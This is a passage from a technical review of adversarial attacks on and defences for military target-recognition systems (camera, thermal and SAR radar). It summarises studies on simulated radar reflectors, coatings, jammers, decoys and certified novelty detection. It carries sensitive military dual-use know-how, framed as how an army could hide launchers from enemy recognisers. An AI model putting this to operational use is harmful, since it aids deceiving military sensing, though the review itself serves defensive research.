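The same formula applies to repeated looks with one camera. Ten independent looks at d = 0.1 could raise the combined distance to as much as 0.65. But ten frames from the same angle are nearly identical and add little, so a drone would have to see the object from different sides or at different times.

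Comparing sensors can also expose a decoy that would pass as real on each sensor alone. Suppose real tanks are moving with hot engines half the time and stationary with cold engines the other half. A decoy also moves half the time and is hot half the time, but its heater runs at random, regardless of whether it is moving. Tanks and decoys then have the same share of moving objects on camera and the same share of hot objects on the thermal sensor, so d is zero for each sensor. But half of the decoys are either moving and cold or stationary and hot, which real tanks in this example never are. A test for that mismatch would catch 50% of decoys with no false alarms. The mismatch would be less clear in practice because real engines stay warm after a tank stops.

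This advantage disappears if the recogniser processes each sensor separately and averages the confidence scores. To keep it, the recogniser has to learn which combinations of readings are normal, which requires training images taken by both sensors at the same moment. *Stealthy in Semantics, Antagonistic in Space* (2026) describes an attack on detectors that use visible and infrared images together, so adding a thermal camera makes an attack harder but does not rule it out.

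## Radar images and added reflectors

Radar could serve as the second sensor. Its echoes depend on an object's shape and materials, so a painted pattern that fools a camera will hardly change them. Synthetic aperture radar (SAR) also works at night and through cloud and smoke. To deceive it, an adversary has to change how a vehicle reflects radio waves. Researchers have simulated several ways to do this, mostly by adding reflectors.

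### How a vehicle appears in a SAR image

A synthetic aperture radar (SAR) sends out pulses and records the echoes as it flies past a vehicle. The delay of an echo gives the distance to the reflector, and the way the echo changes as the radar moves gives the reflector's position along the flight path. A flat plate usually reflects the pulse away from the radar, as a mirror would, but a corner where two or three plates meet can send it straight back. A tank therefore appears as a few bright points with a dark radar shadow behind them. The image is also full of grainy noise called speckle.

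Engineers describe such an image with a scattering model, which treats the whole echo as the sum of echoes from separate sources, called scatterers. In its simplest form, the model is

E(f, φ) = Σᵢ Aᵢ exp(−j · 4πf (xᵢ cos φ + yᵢ sin φ) / c)

where E is the echo at radio frequency f and viewing angle φ, c is the speed of light, and j is the square root of −1. Each scatterer i has a strength Aᵢ and a position (xᵢ, yᵢ). A Fourier transform turns the echoes into an image. The version used in most attacks has four more parameters per scatterer, which describe its length, its orientation, and how its echo varies with frequency and angle.

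Radar echoes are waves, so they can reinforce or cancel each other. The radar that recorded the MSTAR vehicle images used a wavelength of about 3 cm, while each pixel covers about 30 cm. If two scatterers in the same pixel have strengths of 1 and 0.8, their combined strength is 1.8 when their echoes arrive in step and 0.2 when they arrive exactly out of step. Moving one scatterer less than a centimetre towards the radar can change the combined strength from one value to the other.

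Early attacks on SAR recognisers ignored this physics and changed pixels directly. Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2023) object in *Realistic Scatterer Based Adversarial Attacks on SAR Image Classifiers* that the radar system generates the image internally, so an adversary would have to break into it to edit the pixels. An object on the ground also couldn't reproduce an arbitrary pattern of pixels, because the echo from one scatterer spreads over several neighbouring pixels in a shape that depends on the scatterer and the radar. A digital attack on an image of 88 by 88 pixels can set 7,744 values independently, while three added scatterers have only 21 parameters in total.

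### Adding scatterers

Peng, Peng and colleagues (2022), in *Scattering Model Guided Adversarial Examples for SAR Target Recognition*, used the scattering model as a constraint on the attack:

maximise L(f(x + I(Θ)), y) subject to θ_min ≤ θᵢ ≤ θ_max for each scatterer i

Here x is the original image, y is its correct label, and L is the recogniser's classification loss. Θ contains the parameters θᵢ of all the added scatterers, and I(Θ) is their simulated image. The perturbation budget limits the number of scatterers and the range of each parameter, rather than the pixel changes. No added scatterer could be brighter than the vehicle's strongest echo.

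The test used 1,000 MSTAR images that eight networks had all classified correctly. With white-box access, the attack made the networks mislabel an average of 53.7% of images with one scatterer, 77.1% with two and 87.2% with three. The scatterers withstood random noise and filtering better than pixel attacks did. They transferred less well to other networks. Sets of three designed on VGG11 fooled the other seven networks 33.0% of the time on average.

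Real reflectors might not work as well as the simulated ones. The search could put scatterers in the radar shadow, where a real object would return almost nothing because the pulse barely reaches it. Peng and colleagues also added the simulated scatterers' brightness to the original image's. They justify this by the linearity of the Fourier transform, but that argument holds only before the processor discards the phase of the echoes. In the two-scatterer example, adding brightness always gives 1.8, although the true value could be anywhere from 0.2 to 1.8.

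Ye and colleagues dealt with the shadow problem by requiring every scatterer to sit on the vehicle, so that it would also move with the vehicle. Their attack had higher success rates than the 2022 method on nine networks, but the comparison favoured it because they discarded any scatterer that the older method had placed off the vehicle. In *Uncertainty-Aware SAR ATR*, Ye, Kannan and colleagues (2024) report how the on-vehicle attack affected the accuracy of three networks. One scatterer cut accuracy from 97–98% to 38–48%, and three cut it to 8–17%. These scatterers were also simulated, and the error from adding brightness is more likely to matter when they are on the vehicle, because they overlap the vehicle's own strong echoes.

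Both methods design the scatterers for a single image, so the attacker must know the direction from which the radar will look. Lemeire, Law and colleagues (2025), in *SAIPAS*, removed this requirement by optimising one arrangement of four simulated metal corner reflectors over many viewing angles, as attacks on cameras do with painted patterns. The attack had white-box access to AConvNet, a network designed for SAR images, and made it mislabel 69.1% of the images it had classified correctly. Eight optimised reflectors raised the rate to 82.2%. Four randomly arranged reflectors achieved only 7.4%, so bright points alone seldom fooled the network.

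The attack is much easier when the attacker knows the viewing angle. With one reflector and the exact angle, the success rate reached 99.2%, though this test used only the images used to optimise the attack. When the attacker's estimate could be wrong by up to 45 degrees, the rate fell to 47.3%.

The simulation omits radar shadowing and echoes between the reflectors and the hull. It also assumes that the crew knows the radar's specifications and can position each reflector precisely. All the MSTAR images of a given vehicle type in this test show the same physical scene, so the results don't show whether the same reflector arrangement would work on another vehicle of that type. Lemeire and colleagues state that nobody has physically demonstrated an attack of this kind on a SAR system.

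### Weakening the echo

An adversary could also make a vehicle reflect less. Cui, Duan and colleagues (2024), in *SAR-AE-SFP*, call scatterer attacks "pseudo physics" because they start from a single finished image and don't model how the change would look as the target moves. They attacked a 3D model of a vehicle in a ray-tracing simulator, which follows radar beams as they bounce between surfaces. For each small surface, the attack mixes the vehicle's reflectivity with that of the ground:

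F_new = (1 − a) F_vehicle + a F_ground

The simulator provides no gradients, so Cui and colleagues estimated them by changing the reflectivity slightly and simulating the image again. They report that their attack improved on pixel attacks by more than 30% against convolutional networks and more than 13% against transformers. A real crew would need coatings with the right reflectivity for each part of the vehicle. The simulator approximates radar echoes with formulas from optics.

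*Towards Physically Realizable Adversarial Attenuation Patch against SAR Object Detection* (Zhang, Qin and Wang, April 2026) proposes using a jammer to weaken the echoes of ships. The attack subtracts an optimised pattern from the pixels where a ship appears. On 100 images from a public SAR ship dataset, with white-box access to a YOLOv5 detector, it cut average precision from 97.9% to 37.2%. The detector missed 41% of ships, up from 4%, and reported about one false ship per image. The altered images also fooled other YOLO detectors.

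The best competing attack cut precision only to 64.0%, but Zhang and colleagues placed its pattern at random and used the ships' known positions to place their own. They don't report a comparison with plain darkening of the same strength, so it's unclear how much the optimised pattern contributed. The jammer is only a proposal. Its signal would have to arrive out of step with the ship's echo to weaken it, and a small timing error could make the ship brighter instead.

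### An attacker who simulates their own vehicles

Most of these attacks need the recogniser's weights, which an army would keep secret. Transfer attacks avoid this, but researchers usually train the substitute network on the same measured radar images as the victim network, and an army would protect those too. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who has neither the weights nor the measured images. This attacker simulates SAR images of its own vehicles, trains a substitute network on them, and designs the attack on the simulated images. The attack must then work when applied to measured images of those vehicles, against a network trained on measured images.

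This suits an army that wants to hide its own equipment. It knows the shape and materials of its launcher better than the opponent does, and can simulate the launcher before any enemy radar has seen it. It also needs the radar's frequency, resolution and viewing direction, which it can learn from intelligence and intercepted signals. If the radar is on a satellite, the army can work out the viewing direction from the orbit.

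The study used SAMPLE, a US Air Force data set with 1,345 pairs of measured and simulated images of ten vehicle types. The first tests changed pixels by up to 16/255 and measured the average success rate against eleven networks trained on measured images. PGD succeeded 51.9% of the time when the substitute network was trained on measured images and 25.0% when it was trained on simulated ones. Random noise succeeded less than 0.2% of the time.

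Peng and colleagues then improved the simulation-trained substitute without using the victim networks or any measured images. They fine-tuned it so that its gradients changed less when they added noise to an image, and adjusted its architecture to make its response smoother. The success rate rose to 47.4%, closing most of the gap with the rate for a substitute trained on measured data.

The changes that made the substitute better for attacks also made it worse at recognising vehicles. Averaged over five runs, its accuracy on measured images fell from 66% to 47%. Training on noisy images had the opposite effect, raising accuracy to 91% but lowering attack success from 25% to 18%. A defender therefore can't assume that an opponent whose simulations produce a poor recogniser would also produce poor attacks.

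The study also tested sets of three simulated scatterers, designed with the 2022 method, on 100 measured images. The scatterers fooled four networks 26% of the time on average, or 35% with the improved substitute. Conditions favoured the attacker because every simulated image had a measured counterpart taken from the same angle. The victim networks had also trained on the measured images that the attack altered, so they might respond differently to new images. Success rates fell when the substitute and victim networks shared less training data.

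None of these studies used measured reflectors. The table gives the main results.

| Study | Images | Change to the echoes | What the attacker knew | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peng and colleagues, 2022 | Measured, vehicles | Three simulated scatterers | Network weights | 87.2% misclassified |
| Ye and colleagues, 2024 | Measured, vehicles | Three simulated scatterers on the vehicle | Network weights | Accuracy of 8% to 17% |
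| Peng and colleagues, 2024 | Measured, vehicles | Three simulated scatterers | Simulations of its own vehicles | 26% to 35% misclassified |
| Lemeire and colleagues | Measured, vehicles | Four simulated reflectors | Network weights but not the viewing angle | 69.1% misclassified |
| Zhang and colleagues | Measured, ships | Digital darkening | Detector weights | Average precision 97.9% → 37.2% |

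### Radar decoys

Reflectors can also imitate a target that isn't there. A corner reflector is cheap and gives a strong echo, but in a detailed SAR image it is only one bright point. A tank has several, and their brightness changes with the viewing angle. A decoy has to reproduce that behaviour at every angle from which the radar might image it. If it matches a tank only from the front, it would look unfamiliar from the side, and a novelty flag could catch it.

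A decoy whose echoes match a tank's from all those directions would be as hard to flag as a perfect visual decoy. The attack studies all start from images of real vehicles or ships, so they don't measure how often a SAR recogniser accepts a decoy. In the test by Zhang and colleagues, a detector reported ships that didn't exist, but the cause was a digital pattern, not an object at sea.

### Uncertainty scores for radar targets

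All these attacks aim to change a label or disrupt detection. Researchers have also built SAR recognisers that reject unfamiliar targets. *Electromagnetic Scattering Kernel Guided Reciprocal Point Learning for SAR Open-Set Recognition* (2024) lists several, including one that measures how much an image's features diverge from those of the training set and one that compares a neural network's score with a fixed threshold. Nobody appears to have published an attack that disguises an unfamiliar vehicle so that such a system fails to reject it, or one that deliberately lowers any uncertainty score for a SAR image.

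The closest work is a 2024 study by Ye and colleagues, which used uncertainty to detect added scatterers. They trained three Bayesian neural networks on the ten MSTAR vehicle types and scored each image by the disagreement among sampled predictions. Each test set contained 500 ordinary images and 500 with one, two or three simulated scatterers. AUROC was close to 90% throughout. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the method detected between 66% and 86% of the attacked images. If 10 vehicles in 1,000 carried scatterers, it would flag 7 to 9 of them, along with 99 ordinary vehicles.

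Human review of flagged images also helps less with radar, because SAR images are hard for people to interpret. Ye and colleagues therefore highlighted the pixels that most influenced the network. The 100 most influential pixels included 69% to 94% of the added scatterers.

These results don't show that the score would withstand an adaptive adversary. The attack was designed only to lower the network's confidence in the correct label and could stop once that confidence was low, so many of the altered images may have remained near a class boundary, where the network is uncertain. Ye and colleagues also used 50 images altered by the same attack to help choose the threshold, and a defender facing a new attack would not have such images. The method follows Smith and Gal, whose evidence for disagreement scores came from faulty code. Attacks that target uncertainty have already defeated similar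 Bayesian networks on ordinary images.

Even a label attack can produce a confident error on a SAR image. In one example from the 2022 study by Peng and colleagues, added scatterers made AConvNet classify a 2S1 self-propelled howitzer (which the paper calls a rocket launcher) as a tank with 97.4% confidence. A flag based on softmax confidence would not have caught this error.

An attacker could probably use scatterers to lower an uncertainty score too. The scattering model lets the attacker calculate how each parameter affects the image, so the optimisation only needs the score in place of the classification loss. Results from ordinary images support this. *Familiarity-Based Open-Set Recognition Under Adversarial Attacks* (2023) discusses a prediction that attackers can easily hide a new object by raising the logit of at least one known class. *A Critical Evaluation of Open-World Machine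 Learning* (2020) reports that, in most tests, nearly all altered unfamiliar images passed the detector and received the label the attacker had chosen. Those tests used networks trained on CIFAR-10 and allowed every pixel to change by up to 8 brightness steps.

Success rates from pixel attacks don't apply to added reflectors, because a few scatterers give an attacker far less control than thousands of pixels. Reflectors leave most of the launcher's own echoes in place, but they may still fool an uncertainty score based on logits or evidence, as with the launcher whose exaggerated wheels outweighed its tube. A distance-based uncertainty score might rise instead, because the extra reflectors could make the launcher look less like the training images. Absorbent coatings might remove some of the revealing echoes, but so far researchers have tested them only in simulation and only for their effect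 on predicted labels.

The transfer rates of 26% to 35% also do not predict how often an army could hide a new launcher from an unknown recogniser. They count every wrong label, even those the network was uncertain about, so the rate of confident errors may be lower. However, an unfamiliar launcher has no correct label to overcome, which could make the task easier. Researchers could run a first test without new radar data by holding out some MSTAR vehicle types, as Lee and Kim did, adding simulated scatterers to lower those vehicles' uncertainty scores, and counting how many scores fall below the threshold.

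## Defences and what they can guarantee

Ordinary training never penalises a recogniser for being confident about a disguised launcher, because the training set contains no launchers. Some defenders add that penalty by training on altered images. Others leave the network as it is and average its uncertainty score over noisy copies of each image. A third group builds networks for which they can prove how far an attack can move the score. Only the proofs hold against every attack within their limits, but those limits cover changes to the image far smaller than a coat of paint would cause.

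### Training on attacked images

Sehwag and colleagues found that adversarial training protects familiar images much better than unfamiliar ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Out-of-distribution Detection for Neural Networks*, tried to close that gap with a method called ALOE. It builds on outlier exposure, in which engineers add a large collection of images that belong to none of the known classes. The network learns to give these outliers the same probability for every class, which for the four-vehicle recogniser would be 25% each. ALOE attacks each outlier x before the network trains on it, so the loss becomes

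max J(x*, U) over all x* with ‖x* − x‖ ≤ ε

where J is the cross-entropy between the network's output and the uniform distribution U. Finding the maximum amounts to an uncertainty-suppression attack, because it looks for the change that makes the network most confident. Training then reduces that confidence. ALOE attacks the familiar training images as well. Chen and colleagues reported that it improved AUROC by 58.4% on CIFAR-10 and 46.6% on CIFAR-100.

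The result depends on which outliers the engineers choose. *ATOM* (2020), by the same team, points out that most randomly chosen outliers are easy to reject and so do little to tighten the boundary around the familiar classes. It selects outliers close to the boundary, which leaves a margin that a small change cannot cross. *RODEO* (2025) proposes that outliers should be diverse and close to the familiar images but clearly different in kind, and generates artificial ones to meet these conditions. For a vehicle recogniser, good outliers would be images of other trucks and launchers, which an army may have few of.

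*Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!* (Azizmalayeri et al., 2022) showed how much worse detectors perform when an adversary attacks both familiar and unfamiliar images. The paper's defence, ATD, adds a discriminator trained to tell the two apart under attack.

Later tests have not confirmed all the early claims. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, retrained ATOM and ACET, an earlier method that also trains on attacked outliers. They then attacked the novelty score directly, using several search methods and many starting points. At a budget of 0.01 per pixel, about 2.5 brightness steps, ATOM's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 20–24% for three sets of unfamiliar photographs, and ACET's fell below 5%. The versions that ATOM's developers had trained did even worse.

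In a 2020 study by the same three researchers, ACET had scored 88% against attacked house numbers, also at a budget of 0.01. That study used a different network, different outliers and different attacks, so the cause of the drop is uncertain. Meinke and colleagues observed that training with either method sometimes produces almost no robustness. On CIFAR-100, their ATOM network did withstand attacks fairly well, with an AUROC of 50% to 76% on photographs, but it classified 68% of images correctly, compared with 77% for ordinary training.

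### The sharpness-aware defence

In *Sharpness-Aware Geometric Defense for Robust Out-Of-Distribution Detection*, Li, Chang and Chen (2025) proposed SaGD, which trains only on attacked familiar images, without outliers. It scores a new image by its distance from a nearby training image in the network's features. Those features combine two curved spaces, a sphere and a hyperbolic space, which Li and colleagues expect to describe the familiar classes more fully than either would alone.

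The term "sharpness" refers to the training loss. Adversarial training tends to produce a rugged loss, which rises steeply when the network's weights θ change slightly, and this makes it hard for training to settle. Li and colleagues reduce the sharpness

max L(θ + d) − L(θ) over all d with ‖d‖ ≤ ρ

where L is the loss and d is a small change to the weights. At each step, the algorithm moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the weights. This favours weights whose neighbours also have a low loss.

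The table gives the AUROC, in per cent, averaged over six unfamiliar image sets. The last column averages the result without an attack and the results under five attacks at 8/255.

| Familiar images | Method | No attack | PGD | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | ATOM | 88.2 | 72.6 | 79.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | ATD | 94.2 | 79.6 | 87.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | SaGD | 95.8 | 94.7 | 94.8 |
| CIFAR-100 | ATOM | 79.3 | 78.5 | 80.1 |
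| CIFAR-100 | ATD | 82.9 | 66.2 | 77.4 |
| CIFAR-100 | SaGD | 87.3 | 88.1 | 87.6 |

These figures almost certainly overstate how well SaGD would resist uncertainty suppression, because the attacks came from a standard toolbox and were designed to change labels. Li and colleagues describe no attack that tries to reduce SaGD's own distance score. On CIFAR-100, SaGD did slightly better under PGD than with no attack.

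Comparisons with other studies also suggest that the attacks were weak. ATOM kept an AUROC of 72.6% here at 8/255, but Meinke and colleagues reduced it to below 25% with less than a third of that budget. An undefended entropy score kept 48% under PGD, but a closely related score fell to 3.5% when Stoica and colleagues attacked it directly at the same budget. Li and colleagues also ran stronger versions of PGD, with up to 1,000 steps, and AutoAttack, which combines several attacks. SaGD's AUROC stayed at 93% or above, but more steps don't help much if the attack pursues the wrong objective.

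In Li and colleagues' tests of SaGD, training on attacked images mattered much more to AUROC than the sharpness step. Removing the sharpness step lowered average AUROC on CIFAR-10 only from 94.8% to 94.5%, although it raised the false-positive rate from 28% to 32%. Removing the attacked images lowered AUROC to 80.4%. The type of attack used in training also mattered. SaGD uses Jitter, which rescales the network's output and adds noise to the attack's objective. When Li and colleagues trained with PGD instead, AUROC was 95% against single-step attacks but only 60% on unaltered images. A defence can therefore adapt so closely to one attack that it performs worse when there is no attack.

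### Averaging over noisy copies

Stoica and colleagues developed ROSS, which works with a network that engineers have already trained. It takes any existing score that is higher for familiar images, such as softmax confidence, and computes it for 25 copies of the image, each with different random noise. ROSS then uses two numbers:

- m, the median of the 25 scores;
- s, the median distance of the scores from m, which measures their spread.

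The method assumes that noise changes the score less for familiar images than for unfamiliar ones. It therefore gives a bonus for stability, but only if the median is already high enough:

ROSS = min(m, t) + max(0, m − t) · (1 + λ/s)

Here t is the value that 95% of familiar validation images exceed, and λ, usually 0.05, sets the size of the bonus. Suppose t is 0.6. A real truck with a median of 0.9 and a spread of 0.02 scores 0.6 + 0.3 × 3.5 = 1.65. An unfamiliar launcher with a median of 0.8 and a spread of 0.1 scores 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.5 = 0.9. The ROSS scores are much further apart than the medians. An object with a median of 0.4 gets no bonus, so its score is 0.4.

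If the system wrongly flags 5% of familiar images or fewer, the spread has no effect and ROSS makes the same decisions as the median alone. This follows from the formula, because at t or any lower threshold, an image's ROSS score exceeds the threshold exactly when its median does. In one set of tests without attacks, ROSS lowered the average FPR95 from 53.8% to 45.8%, but at those thresholds the system flags about half of familiar images.

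ROSS clearly did better than an undefended score under attack. Stoica and colleagues used 40 steps of PGD to make unfamiliar images look familiar and averaged the AUROC over six image sets. On CIFAR-10, with an attack budget of 8/255, the AUROC of softmax confidence was 3.8% without ROSS and 52.7% with it, close to chance. The best version of ROSS, based on an image's distance from the boundaries between classes, reached 58.8%. On CIFAR-100, ROSS raised the AUROC of softmax confidence from 5.7% to 37.5%, so the network still usually rated an attacked image as more familiar than a genuinely familiar one. At the smaller budget of 4/255 on CIFAR-10, softmax confidence improved from 25.1% to 70.0%.

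Those attacks followed the gradient of the base score, not of ROSS. In an appendix, Stoica and colleagues report an adaptive attack that targets ROSS itself by averaging gradients over random noise. It was weaker than the original attack, leaving AUROC about 3 points higher. They explain that such averaging helps an attacker only when the noise is much stronger than in ROSS. That could explain why the adaptive attack did no better than the original, but not why it did worse. An attacker who targets ROSS can start from the image that the simpler attack produced and keep it if the search finds nothing better, so a well-run adaptive attack should do at least as well.

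The adaptive test also used only 5 noisy copies and a budget of 4/255, so nobody has shown that ROSS keeps an AUROC of 53% at 8/255 against an attacker who optimises against it. The true figure may be lower. Black-box attacks did not reliably lower the score at budgets up to 8/255.

Noise also makes unaltered images harder to recognise. The table gives the AUROC on CIFAR-10, in per cent, for ROSS with a generalised entropy score.

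| Standard deviation of the noise | No attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2 | 77.7 | 55.7 | 18.9 |
| 0.05 | 89.6 | 79.3 | 66.7 | 43.9 |
| 0.1 | 84.7 | 78.8 | 71.6 | 54.3 |
| 0.25 | 58.8 | 57.7 | 57.2 | 50.5 |

Stoica and colleagues chose a noise level of 0.1, which lowers AUROC by 6 points compared with the lowest level when there is no attack. A desktop graphics card processes the 25 copies together in 11.4 milliseconds, compared with 9.6 for a single image, but a small processor in a munition might have to run them one after another.

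### What random noise can prove

ROSS has no certificate, but the same kind of noise can provide one. Altering an image shifts the distribution of its noisy copies. If the shift is small compared with the noise, the two distributions overlap so much that an outcome that was rare before can't become common afterwards.

Suppose a flag accepts an image if more than half of its noisy copies look familiar. Let q be the share of familiar-looking copies for an unaltered launcher, and let σ be the standard deviation of the noise. After a change of Euclidean size ε, that share is at most

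Φ(Φ⁻¹(q) + ε/σ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The flag holds as long as the result is below 50%, which means that ε must be less than −σΦ⁻¹(q). If σ is 0.1 and 1% of the copies look familiar, the flag is certain to hold for changes up to 0.23. Spread evenly over a CIFAR-sized image, that is about one brightness step in 255.

The defender can only estimate q from a sample. If all 25 copies look unfamiliar, they can be 95% confident that q is below 11%, which guarantees a radius of 0.12. With 1,000 copies, the radius is 0.27. Stronger noise enlarges the radius in proportion to σ if q stays the same, but it rarely does, because heavy noise hides the features that distinguish a launcher from a truck. The heaviest noise in the ROSS tests had this effect even without an attack. When Kopetzki and colleagues applied such certificates to evidential networks, the guarantee at a radius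 of 0.5 ruled out almost nothing.

### Interval bounds

*Certifiably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data* (Bitterwolf, Meinke and Hein, 2020) uses interval bound propagation, which needs no random sampling. The method replaces each pixel with the range of values the attacker could give it, then calculates the range of every unit in the network, layer by layer. For example, suppose a unit doubles one pixel and subtracts another. If the pixels are 0.5 and 0.4 and each may change by up to 0.01, the unit's output can range from 2 × 0.49 − 0.41 = 0.57 to 2 × 0.51 − 0.39 = 0.63.

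At the last layer, the method gives an upper limit uₖⱼ on how far the logit of class k can exceed that of class j. These limits cap the probability of class k:

pₖ ≤ 1 / Σⱼ exp(−uₖⱼ)

If no attack within the budget can raise the truck logit more than 1 above any of the other three, the recogniser's confidence in "truck" can't exceed 47.5%. A flag that rejects anything below 90% would then be certain to catch the launcher if it were labelled a truck.

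The ranges widen with each layer because the calculation combines extremes that may never occur together. Bitterwolf and colleagues therefore developed GOOD, a method that trains networks to keep the cap on confidence low for a collection of 50 million outlier images. In one example, no change of up to 0.01 per pixel could make a CIFAR-10 network more than 22.7% confident about a photograph of a chimpanzee, an animal it had no class for.

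When Bitterwolf and colleagues applied the cap to every outlier during training, AUROC for separating unaltered CIFAR-100 images from CIFAR-10 was 70%, compared with 92% for outlier exposure alone. Some outliers looked like members of the CIFAR-10 classes, so the network could satisfy the cap only by lowering its confidence on familiar images too. Applying the cap to only the easiest 80% of outliers raised AUROC to 86% but weakened the guarantee.

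Meinke and colleagues avoided much of this cost by splitting the work between two networks. In their system, ProoD, a small discriminator estimates the probability r that an image is familiar, and engineers train it so that interval bounds can cap r. A separate classifier produces class probabilities c in the ordinary way. The system combines them for each of K classes:

pₖ = r · cₖ + (1 − r) / K

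Suppose an attack makes a four-class classifier 100% confident that an unfamiliar launcher is a truck, but r, the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the object is familiar, provably can't exceed 20%. The combined confidence is then at most 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.25 = 40%. The classifier can have any architecture, because the proof depends only on the discriminator. ProoD classified 95.0% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, the same as a classifier with ordinary training. Engineers can also add the discriminator to an existing classifier, with slightly weaker guarantees.

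ProoD also corrects the overconfidence that Hein and colleagues proved for inputs far from the training data. The discriminator's last layer has only negative weights, and the units that feed it are never negative. As an input grows in almost any direction, those units grow too, so r falls towards zero and every class probability approaches 1/K.

The table shows AUROC without an attack and guaranteed AUROC, both in per cent. The guaranteed figure is calculated as if every unfamiliar image reached the highest confidence the bounds allow. The two methods used different outliers, so small differences between their results mean little.

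| Method | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | Largest change per pixel | No attack | Guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GOOD | Digits | Clothing | 0.3 | 100.0 | 78.0 |
| GOOD | Digits | Letters | 0.3 | 99.0 | 3.3 |
| GOOD | House numbers | CIFAR-10 | 0.03 | 99.7 | 98.1 |
| GOOD, all outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 70.0 | 54.2 |
| GOOD, 80% of outliers | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 85.6 | 42.3 |
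| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | 0.01 | 89.8 | 46.1 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-10 | House numbers | 0.01 | 98.3 | 53.3 |
| ProoD | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-10 | 0.01 | 76.6 | 17.3 |
| ProoD | Animals | Aircraft | 0.01 | 99.8 | 67.4 |

The guarantee is strong only when unfamiliar inputs look very different from familiar ones. For a network trained on digits, the guarantee almost disappeared on letters, which look similar, even though detection was excellent without an attack. A launcher also looks similar to the trucks around it.

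A guaranteed AUROC around 50% is still better than outlier exposure alone, whose AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell below 3% under attack. But AUROC averages over all thresholds, and a fielded system uses one. Meinke and colleagues found that no existing method, including theirs, gave a useful guaranteed limit on the false-positive rate at 95% detection. ProoD's guaranteed AUROC was within 1.5 points of its AUROC under their attacks, so the weakness lies in the network, and a better proof technique would not help much.

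### Robust conformal prediction

Conformal prediction guarantees a maximum rate of false alarms. For example, an engineer scores 999 familiar images that the network didn't train on and sets the threshold for flagging an image at the 950th lowest uncertainty score. If later familiar images come from the same source, the chance of flagging any one of them is at most 5%, however good or bad the network is.

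Robust versions preserve this guarantee when an adversary alters familiar images. They use a method such as randomized smoothing to calculate how much a change within the budget could raise a score, then raise the threshold by that amount. If the threshold is 0.6 and an attack can add up to 0.1, the new threshold is 0.7. This protects operators against an adversary who wants to flood them with referrals.

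Setting an uncertainty threshold from calibration images does not protect against uncertainty suppression. An unfamiliar launcher doesn't come from the same source as those images, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. Raising the threshold to 0.7 even helps the launcher's crew, who then need to lower its uncertainty score only to that level. Many systems use conformal prediction to produce a list of possible labels that includes the correct one 95% of the time. That guarantee doesn't cover the launcher either, because none of the available labels is correct.

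### Why these certificates don't cover repainting

Paint can change a vehicle's pixel values by 0.3 or more, which is at least 30 times the radius that ProoD certifies on CIFAR-10. GOOD certified changes of 0.3 only for handwritten digits. Outside the certified radius, the certificate gives no evidence about whether the detector will still flag the vehicle as unfamiliar.

A certificate also covers only changes to one particular image. To use it against a disguise, the defender would need an image of the launcher taken before the crew painted it. In the field, the recogniser receives only images of the painted launcher. A certificate calculated for one of those images would show that the decision is stable, but the decision could still be wrong.

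Enlarging the radius can't solve the problem completely. A certificate for a launcher must stop short of the nearest image that the recogniser has to accept, such as one of a real truck in the same place and pose. A coat of paint may change the launcher's image more than replacing the launcher with the truck would. A useful certificate would have to cover every paint pattern on a vehicle of a given shape, rather than every small change to its pixels. None of the methods above provides one. Other researchers have certified classifiers against arbitrary changes within a small patch, which comes closer to covering a painted panel but not a fully painted vehicle.

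### Is detection easier than classification?

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detecting an attack and classifying the attacked image correctly are closely related tasks. Many defenders have assumed that detection is easier, but Carlini and Wagner had already cast doubt on this in 2017 by defeating ten detectors.

The theorem concerns a classifier that can also reject an image. It counts as robust at a distance ε from a familiar image if it classifies the original correctly and, for every altered version within ε, either gives the right label or rejects it. Tramèr shows how to turn such a detector into a classifier that never rejects and is robust at ε/2:

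1. Run the detector on the image. If it gives a label, use that label.
2. If it rejects the image, search for another image within ε/2 that it accepts, and use that image's label.

Suppose an attacker has altered a truck image by at most ε/2. The original is then within ε/2 of the altered image, so the search has at least one acceptable image to find. Any image it finds is at most ε/2 + ε/2 = ε from the original. The detector is robust within that distance, so it labels any image it accepts there "truck". A similar construction turns a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a detector that is robust at ε.

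The search in step 2 would take far too long for a real network. Tramèr argues that the result is still a good test of whether a claim is plausible, because the construction needs no extra training data, and lack of data appears to limit robust classifiers more than lack of computing power. For 12 of 14 published detectors, the claimed results implied a classifier far more robust than the best then known. One of the 12 was the Mahalanobis detector of Lee and colleagues, whose results against label attacks at 20/255 implied a classifier with at least 81% accuracy at 10/255, where the best real one reached 59%. Most of the 14 studies had tested only fixed attacks that took no account of the detector.

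One detector was claimed to withstand changes to images of digits that were larger than the average distance between an image of a digit and the nearest image of a different digit. An attacker allowed changes that large could replace the image with one of a different digit.

Tramèr's theorem covers altered versions of familiar images, each of which has a correct label. Much of the argument also applies to a disguised launcher, which has no correct label. Suppose a flag accepts unaltered trucks and rejects every version of a launcher within ε. A new test could accept an image if the flag accepts at least one image within ε/2 of it. A truck altered by up to ε/2 would pass, because the original truck is within ε/2 of it. A launcher altered by up to ε/2 would fail, because every image within ε/2 of it is within ε of the original launcher, and the flag rejects all of those. The new test would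 therefore resist attacks in both directions at ε/2, although it would be slow.

The theorem doesn't rule out a robust flag. It only links the difficulty of detection to that of classification, and people can tell slightly altered trucks and launchers apart, so a robust test exists in principle. The theorem also requires a distance measure that obeys the triangle inequality, because its proof combines two changes of size ε/2 into one of size at most ε. Tramèr notes that patch size doesn't qualify, since two small patches can alter distant parts of an image that no single small patch covers. Detecting a painted panel could therefore be much easier than classifying the vehicle beneath it.

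### When a network can learn to flag the unfamiliar

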